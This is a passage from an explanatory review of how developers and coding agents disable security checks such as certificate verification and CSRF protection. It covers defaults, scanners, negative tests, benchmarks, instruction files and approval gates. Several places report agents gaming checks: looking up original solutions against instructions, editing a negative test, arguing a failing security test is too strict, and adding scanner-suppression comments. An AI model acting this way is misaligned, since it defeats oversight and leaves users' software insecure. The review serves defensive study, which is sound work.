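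Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, trained one copy of a small model, CodeT5, on 113,811 Python functions and another on the 106,846 that remained after a security scanner, Bandit, had removed suspicious ones. They asked both to write code for five tasks, but most of the output was too broken to judge. In the one task where they could compare security, the model trained on all the functions built a database query unsafely, while the other used a safer method.

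The authors call this weak evidence. CodeT5 had also learned from other code before the experiment, so the filtering affected only the last stage of its training. None of the five tasks involved a disabled security control.

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a larger model, Llama 2. Further training on vulnerability-free code made its output more secure, while training on unchecked code could make it less secure. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on training data, found ten papers that link vulnerable examples to insecure output. In one controlled experiment, researchers planted malicious examples, and the model reproduced them when given a trigger. Models can therefore learn insecure code from examples, but these findings don't show how much ordinary forum code contributes to `verify=False`.

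Insecure code in a request seems to matter less. *SoK* (2025) took 200 functions from real software and gave models either the vulnerable version or the corrected one. Models that saw the corrected code reproduced vulnerabilities no less often. The experiment didn't test the effect of years of forum threads in the training data.

The effect of user ratings is still conjecture. A person who rates an answer by pasting it into a program is like someone accepting an answer on Stack Overflow, and may reward a disabling fix for the same reason. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on ratings of the same answers from two groups of raters, only one of which saw the results of a security test. None of these training experiments did this.

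Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, could have a similar effect if the reward comes only from tests of whether the software works. With the numbers from the earlier calculation, 100 attempts to turn off the control would earn 100 rewards, and 100 attempts at a proper repair would earn 60. Training would then strengthen the model's tendency to turn off the control, even if nobody intended it.

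Developers can add security to the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives function a weight of 0.6 and the result of a Bandit scan a weight of 0.4:

```
reward = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × security score
```

Suppose a failed repair passes no tests but gets a perfect security score. Repairs that work 60% of the time then average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. A disabling fix scores 1 if the scanner misses it and 0.6 if the scanner catches it and gives it a security score of zero. The repairs score higher on average only if the scanner catches more than 60% of disabling fixes.

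In the pilot experiment, the scanner found nothing wrong with any of the generated code, so the security score never varied. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the score changes a model's behaviour.

Rewarding only security would create a different problem, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) therefore also rewards code whose length and structure resemble those of a reference program. That discourages empty answers, but adding `verify=False` barely changes a program's structure, so the vulnerability detector still has to catch it.

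The closest experiment with coding agents is Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *AuraForge* (2026). They note that existing training collections for agents mostly check function. They recorded a stronger model solving programming tasks, kept the runs that passed both functional and security tests, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on them. These are the results on 268 new tasks, with the paper's percentages converted into counts:

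| | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 4 |
| After training | 82 | 18 |

The share of working solutions that were secure rose from 12% to 22%, but the counts are small. The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a model trained on runs selected for function alone, so the gain could have come from copying a better programmer, regardless of which tests the researchers used to select the runs. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

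The researchers also report that in 16% of 5,174 runs on an earlier set of tasks, agents looked up the original solution to pass the tests, mostly in the project's saved history, although their instructions forbade it. This fits the idea that training rewards passing tests by any method, but the researchers didn't test what caused the behavior.

### Why "ready for production" helped

In Deng and colleagues' replay experiment, asking for code "ready for production" roughly halved how often flaws introduced while fixing an error came back. The model and its tools were the same as in the baseline, so in at least some runs the model must already have been able to avoid the flaw, but the short baseline request had not led it to do so.

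The phrase may have changed what the agent counted as finished. Asking the agent to review its own changes helped much less, which suggests that a review helps little if the agent still checks only whether the page works.

It also indicated where the code would run. Turning off a check can be reasonable on a test machine, and someone who asks only for a working login hasn't said whether the code is for one. An agent that assumes it is writing a prototype may be following a rule that is sensible for prototypes but not for the code it was asked to write. A third possibility is that the agent imitates published code, since code described as production-ready is probably more careful than tutorial code. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

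The improvement was larger for unstated security requirements, where failures fell from 16 of 66 runs to 4. Deng and colleagues also tested cases in which the project's instructions asked for something unsafe, and failures rose from one to three of 12 runs. That sample is too small to show much, but there is no sign that the phrase overrides a bad instruction. The researchers concluded from the agents' records that detailed technical requests did worst because they led agents to follow the specification more literally and use less of their own judgment about security.

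### A forum thread and an agent

Trying a repair takes an agent much less effort than it takes a person. If the effort of a proper repair were 0.02 instead of 0.2 in the earlier calculation, trying it before turning off the control would be worthwhile for any penalty above about 0.13. An agent that turns off the control right away is therefore probably not doing so to save effort. It seems more likely that it learned to do this in training or believes the user wants it. Even an agent that tries the repair first can still turn off the control if the repair fails.

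Disagreement stays visible in a forum thread. Akhoundali and colleagues found that most users didn't support the developers who warned about the file-server code, but later readers could still find the warnings. But an agent applies the change itself, so the change can take effect before anyone can object.

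## What keeps the check switched on

A coding agent can turn off a control before anyone sees the change, so a later warning often comes too late. Remedies can work earlier, in the library that contains the check or on the developer's screen. A scan, a test or a human approval step can also stop the change before release.

### Safe defaults and awkward switches

Until late 2014, Python's built-in functions for fetching web pages encrypted HTTPS connections but didn't verify certificates. They raised no error, so developers had little reason to notice. PEP 476, a proposal by the Python developer Alex Gaynor, turned verification on by default starting with versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3, so developers no longer have to do anything to get the protection.

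The new default also caused errors in programs that connected to servers with bad certificates. The proposal describes how to turn verification off for a single connection, and gives a line, which it discourages, that turns it off for all of a program's built-in HTTPS requests:

```
ssl._create_default_https_context = ssl._create_unverified_context
```

The word "unverified" at least shows a reader that the program skips verification. Go's `InsecureSkipVerify` and curl's `--insecure` are even blunter. Such names are easy to search for and hard to overlook in a review, but there is little evidence that they deter anyone who wants an error gone. Most of the Spring applications that Islam and colleagues examined contained `csrf().disable()`, which is also clearly named.

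### Test certificates that stay in test builds

Android's designers tried to remove the need for a dangerous switch. Since Android 7, released in 2016, developers have been able to change an app's connection rules in a settings file called the Network Security Configuration, without writing their own certificate checks. One part of the file applies only to debug builds, the versions that developers run while testing:

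```
<network-security-config>
  <debug-overrides>
    <trust-anchors>
      <certificates src="@raw/test_ca" />
    </trust-anchors>
  </debug-overrides>
</network-security-config>
```

A debug build with this file trusts the test server's certificate authority, and the released app ignores the setting. Google Play refuses debug builds, so a developer who forgets to remove the setting does no harm. This would have helped the developers in Fahl and colleagues' interviews who released their apps with verification still off.

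*Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2021) examined how developers used the file. Of the 1,335,322 free Google Play apps it covered, 99,212 had custom settings, and 88.87% of those weakened Android's defaults.

That percentage makes the problem look worse than it is. Developers who are happy with the defaults don't need a settings file, so most apps that have one belong to developers who wanted to change something. Apps with weakened settings make up 6.6% of the whole collection, and most of those left certificate checks alone but allowed plain HTTP, which has no encryption.

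Allowing plain HTTP is a good example of a disabling fix. Android 9, released in 2018, blocked plain HTTP by default, and apps that used it stopped with an error. Oltrogge and colleagues found that few apps had a settings file before about then and that the number rose steeply afterwards. The timing suggests that many developers first used the file to get rid of the new error.

Of the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later, 84,060 allowed HTTP through the settings file, and another 174,369 apparently did so through an older setting. If the two groups don't overlap, 46% of these apps allowed HTTP and 54% kept the default of blocking it. Some of the 54% would have used HTTPS anyway, so the default wasn't the reason in every case.

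The researchers tested 20 randomly chosen apps with exceptions that allowed HTTP. Thirteen sent user data over it, including account names and passwords in two cases.

Oltrogge and colleagues found working HTTPS for 8,935 apps, about a quarter of the 34,246 that allowed HTTP only for particular sites. That supports a weaker claim than their argument that allowing HTTP was usually unnecessary because the servers often supported HTTPS.

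Some developers were following a library's instructions. The researchers found 1,609 apps with a passage copied from the manual of MoPub, an advertising library, which told developers to allow HTTP everywhere. *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020) had also reported popular libraries that required weaker settings. A safe default doesn't help much if developers have to change it before their apps can show advertisements.

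The debug-only section had mixed success. Developers often inspect an app's traffic with an intercepting proxy, whose certificate they install on their own phone. Since Android 7, apps have rejected user-installed certificates by default. The researchers found 9,904 apps that accepted them only in debug builds, which is the proper fix, and 8,606 that accepted them in the released version. An app could be in both groups, and some developers may have had another reason to accept the certificates.

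The file also can't stop developers from writing their own certificate checks. An app with an empty trust manager accepts every certificate, even if its settings file allows only one.

### Warnings that appear when the code runs

A library can print advice when a program uses it unsafely. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, tested this in an online experiment with 53 participants. They modified an encryption library to warn about weak choices, such as an outdated algorithm or a short key, and suggest a secure alternative. A control group worked without the advice. The warnings significantly improved code security, and 73% of the participants who received the advice fixed their insecure code.

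The result may not carry over well to disabled checks. Someone who picks a weak algorithm may not know anything is wrong until they see the warning, but someone who has just typed `verify=False` has chosen to skip the check, and their program will stop working if they follow the advice. The right fix is also harder to recommend. A library can suggest a better algorithm to everyone, but it can't determine whether a certificate error calls for adding a company's root certificate or repairing the server.

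Requests already prints a warning for every unverified connection. Nobody seems to have measured how often developers then turn verification back on.

*Listen to Developers* (2020), a follow-up on the design of these warnings, points out another weakness in earlier designs, which relied on experts' opinions and on research into warnings for ordinary computer users, without asking software developers what they needed.

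Advice would probably help more in the original error message, before the developer has found a way around the check. A certificate error could include the issuer's name and the setting for adding a trusted authority. SecLog's success with permission errors supports this, although its improved messages went to administrators, not developers.

### What a scanner can match

A scanner can search every change for known ways to turn off a control. A rule for the scanner Semgrep might look like this:

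```
rules:
  - id: requests-without-verification
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This request accepts any certificate.
    pattern: requests.$METHOD(..., verify=False, ...)
```

`$METHOD` stands for any function name, and the dots stand for any other arguments. Bandit has a built-in rule for the same setting. These rules are fast and produce few false alarms, but small differences in the code can defeat them:

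| Code | Does the written pattern match? | Would it help to trace values through the program? |
|---|---|---|
| `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | Yes | Not needed |
| `check = False`, then `requests.get(url, verify=check)` | Not as written | Yes |
| `session.verify = False`, then `session.get(url)` | No | Yes, with a rule for that setting |
| `fetch(url)`, a wrapper from another package that turns verification off | No | Only if the scanner reads that package |
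| `verify=(os.environ["CHECK_TLS"] == "yes")` | No | No, because the value isn't known until the program runs |

Semgrep can trace some simple constants, and CodeQL can follow a value through much of a program, but neither can determine the value of an environment variable on the public server. So a scan of a Node.js program's source won't find `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` if someone sets it in the hosting company's control panel.

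Rules for CSRF protection have similar gaps. *Java Csrf And Xss Protection Disabled*, from the security company Fluid Attacks, describes a rule that looks for a method with "csrf" in its name, followed by `disable` or `ignoringAntMatchers`, so it finds `http.csrf().disable()`. But Spring Security 6 replaced `ignoringAntMatchers` with `ignoringRequestMatchers`, so a rule limited to those two names would miss a newer application that exempts only some of its pages. It would also flag an application that doesn't need the protection because it uses only bearer tokens.

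Scanners have the most trouble detecting changes that have no distinctive name, such as the Supabase bypass route or a deleted role check. Comparing the code before and after a change can help with deletions, but someone still has to decide whether the deleted line mattered.

Someone can also disable a scanner's checks. Bandit ignores a line marked `# nosec`, and Semgrep ignores one marked `# nosemgrep`. A developer or agent told to make the scan pass can add the comment and leave `verify=False` in place. Teams can reduce this risk by having the scanner report new suppression comments to a reviewer.

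### Google Play's scan

In 2016 and 2017, Google announced that its store would block apps with unsafe certificate code. To test the block, Oltrogge and colleagues submitted 18 apps with faults such as an empty trust manager or a host-name verifier that always returns true. They removed any accepted apps immediately, before anyone installed them.

Google Play blocked two of the 18 apps: one that displayed web pages and ignored every certificate error, and one that contained an old version of Acra, a crash-reporting library. When the researchers put the code that ignored certificate errors behind a debug switch, the store accepted the first app. It also accepted every version of the empty trust manager, even though Google had said it would block them and existing research tools could detect them.

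The researchers then scanned 15,000 apps from the store and found suspicious certificate code in 5,511 (36.7%). The scanner couldn't detect whether that code ever ran, so the share of apps whose traffic an attacker could intercept was probably much lower.

Google doesn't publish the details of its checks, and it may have improved them since. Yang and colleagues still found unsafe apps in their 2025 interception tests, although those may include old apps that nobody had updated since the rules took effect.

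### A test that has to fail to connect

A scanner looks for ways of turning off a control. A negative test checks whether the control still works, so it can catch a wrapper or an environment setting that no rule describes. For the download script from the beginning, the test starts an impostor server and expects the script to refuse it:

```python
import ssl, threading
from http.server import HTTPServer, SimpleHTTPRequestHandler
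import pytest, requests
from report import download

@pytest.fixture
def impostor():
    server = HTTPServer(("127.0.0.1", 0), SimpleHTTPRequestHandler)
    tls = ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLS_SERVER)
    tls.load_cert_chain("fake.pem", "fake.key")
    server.socket = tls.wrap_socket(server.socket, server_side=True)
    threading.Thread(target=server.serve_forever, daemon=True).start()
    yield f"https://localhost:{server.server_port}/report.csv"
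    server.shutdown()

def test_refuses_impostor(impostor):
    with pytest.raises(requests.exceptions.SSLError):
        download(impostor)
```

Here `fake.pem` is a self-made certificate for `localhost`, and `download` is the script's own function. If someone adds `verify=False` to that function, it no longer raises an `SSLError`, so the test fails.

A second test should set `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` to `fake.pem` and check that the same download succeeds. This shows that the server works and that the first test's download was refused only because of the certificate. Both tests should run with the settings used on the public server, or they will miss a variable that someone sets only there.

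The exact exception matters because Requests treats an `SSLError` as a kind of connection error, so a test that accepted any connection error would also pass if the impostor server had failed to start. When Wang and colleagues generated security tests for AuraForge, they ruled that connection, import and set-up errors never count as evidence of security. Some tests still had a similar flaw. One counted any exception as a blocked attack, but the program had let the attack through and then crashed for an unrelated reason.

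Tests can also be too particular. Wang and colleagues compared their generated tests with ones that software maintainers had written, using 2,450 working solutions by coding agents:

| | Maintainers' tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

Most of the maintainers' wrong rejections came from tests that required some detail of the original repair. One expected a program to refuse a dangerous file with the words "arbitrary code execution" in the error, and rejected a solution that refused the file in different words. The generated tests more often checked whether the attack had any effect. (The two sets of tests agreed on 93% of the solutions, and the researchers assumed they were right in those cases. A flaw that both sets missed would therefore not count against either.)

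The download test has a mild form of this problem, because it would reject a secure program that used a library other than Requests. A more general test would have the impostor server record the requests it receives, and would pass if there were none. The companion test would then be essential, since a server that never started would also have an empty record.

### Scoring function and security together

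In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues published the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which applies these ideas to coding agents. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code from each project. An agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, which made 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security, and the agent never saw the tests.

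For each task, the functional and security tests use the same route into the program, such as a web address or a command. The program fails the functional tests if an agent stops an attack by shutting down that route, and it fails the security tests if the agent leaves the route open to attack. A test that can't run counts as a failure.

The researchers also checked that the tests measured behaviour. They pasted the lines of the correct repair into each vulnerable program as comments and required the security tests to fail. Some tests in the collection they started from would have passed, because those tests only searched the code for certain words.

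Six models from 2026 produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. They produced code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1% of the tasks, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest.

The result for CSRF was worse. Wu and colleagues tested the six models on four CSRF vulnerabilities at three task sizes, for a total of 72 attempts. The percentages imply that 56 attempts produced working code and only six of those were secure. Because there were only four vulnerabilities, all in PHP projects, this is weak evidence about CSRF in general.

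The benchmark mostly measures whether agents leave out a protection nobody asked for, so the 25.1% isn't the rate at which they disable security controls to fix errors. Its tasks don't begin with an error from a security control, and it has no category for certificate checks. Its scoring method would work well for testing such fixes, though. Researchers could give an agent a program that a control has blocked, and count a repair only if the legitimate request succeeds and the attack still fails.

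Such tests can also select training examples, as AuraForge does. Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of their small model using the maintainers' tests instead of the generated ones. On the same 268 tasks, the percentages imply that this copy produced 68 working solutions, 14 of them secure, compared with 82 and 18 for the copy described earlier. The secure share of working solutions was almost the same, at 21% and 22%. The generated tests covered more tasks, 679 compared with 431, so the extra successes may have come from having more examples rather than better tests.

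An agent with access to a negative test may change it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in *The Memory Trap*. Wu and colleagues' experts read 20 failed runs from each model. They found that when one of Kimi-K3's own tests exposed a security problem, the model sometimes argued that the test was too strict. AuraForge adds its security tests only after the agent has finished, in a fresh copy of the environment, and discards the agent's edits to any file the tests use. A company could do much the same by keeping negative tests where its agents can't edit them.

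### Instruction files

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of a session, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. A useful rule about security errors would include facts as well as a prohibition:

```
If a certificate, CORS, CSRF, permission or login check blocks a
request, find the cause. Do not turn the check off or widen access.
The company's root certificate is /etc/ssl/example-proxy-root.pem.
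The only site allowed to call the API is https://app.example.com.
If you cannot make the repair, stop and say who can.
```

The paths give the agent what it needs for two common repairs, and the last line lets it finish even if the program doesn't work. Nobody appears to have tested whether a file like this stops agents from disabling security controls to fix errors.

The nearest recent evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who repeated all 450 tasks with one sentence added to each request, asking for code that was secure as well as functional:

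| Model | Working, before | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, before | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the sentence helped a great deal, with almost no loss of working code. Deng and colleagues also saw fewer flaws with added security instructions, including in the few cases that began as fixes for an error. But more than half the tasks still lacked a solution that was both working and secure, and the reminder barely helped with vulnerabilities where the agent had to decide which data to withhold.

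In this experiment the reminder was part of the request. A line in an instruction file may have less effect after an agent has spent hours on a stubborn error, because much more text then separates the line from the latest message. An instruction also doesn't block edits, so an agent that ignores it can still edit the file.

### Asking a person first

The harness can enforce a rule by pausing before it carries out an edit. Suppose an agent tries to add `@csrf_exempt` to a payment page. A small program in the harness detects the change, holds it, and shows a person the edit and the error that led to it. The agent can continue with other work, but CSRF protection stays on until someone approves the edit.

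A similar rule can apply when the agent submits its work. Code-hosting services such as GitHub let a team require a named person's approval before anyone merges changes to certain files. Those files should include the security settings, the negative tests, the scanner's configuration and the file that contains the approval rules.

No one seems to have measured how many disabling fixes such rules prevent. Ordinary review did little to filter out the flagged changes in Rabbi and colleagues' study. A person who must approve dozens of harmless edits a day may also stop reading them. Approval will probably work better if approvers get few requests and can see in each one what the change would allow, as administrators could in Multiview's reports.

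A rule that matches the text of a change will miss whatever a scanner misses. A failed negative test is a better trigger because it detects the lost protection no matter how the agent removed it.

Some changes don't need a reviewer because the agent can do its work without permission to make them. In PostgreSQL, for example, an agent that connects through an ordinary account will get a permission error if it tries to turn off row-level security on a table that another account owns. But if the agent also writes the scripts that update the database, and those scripts run automatically as the table's owner, it can still turn off row-level security through them, so a person needs to approve those scripts.
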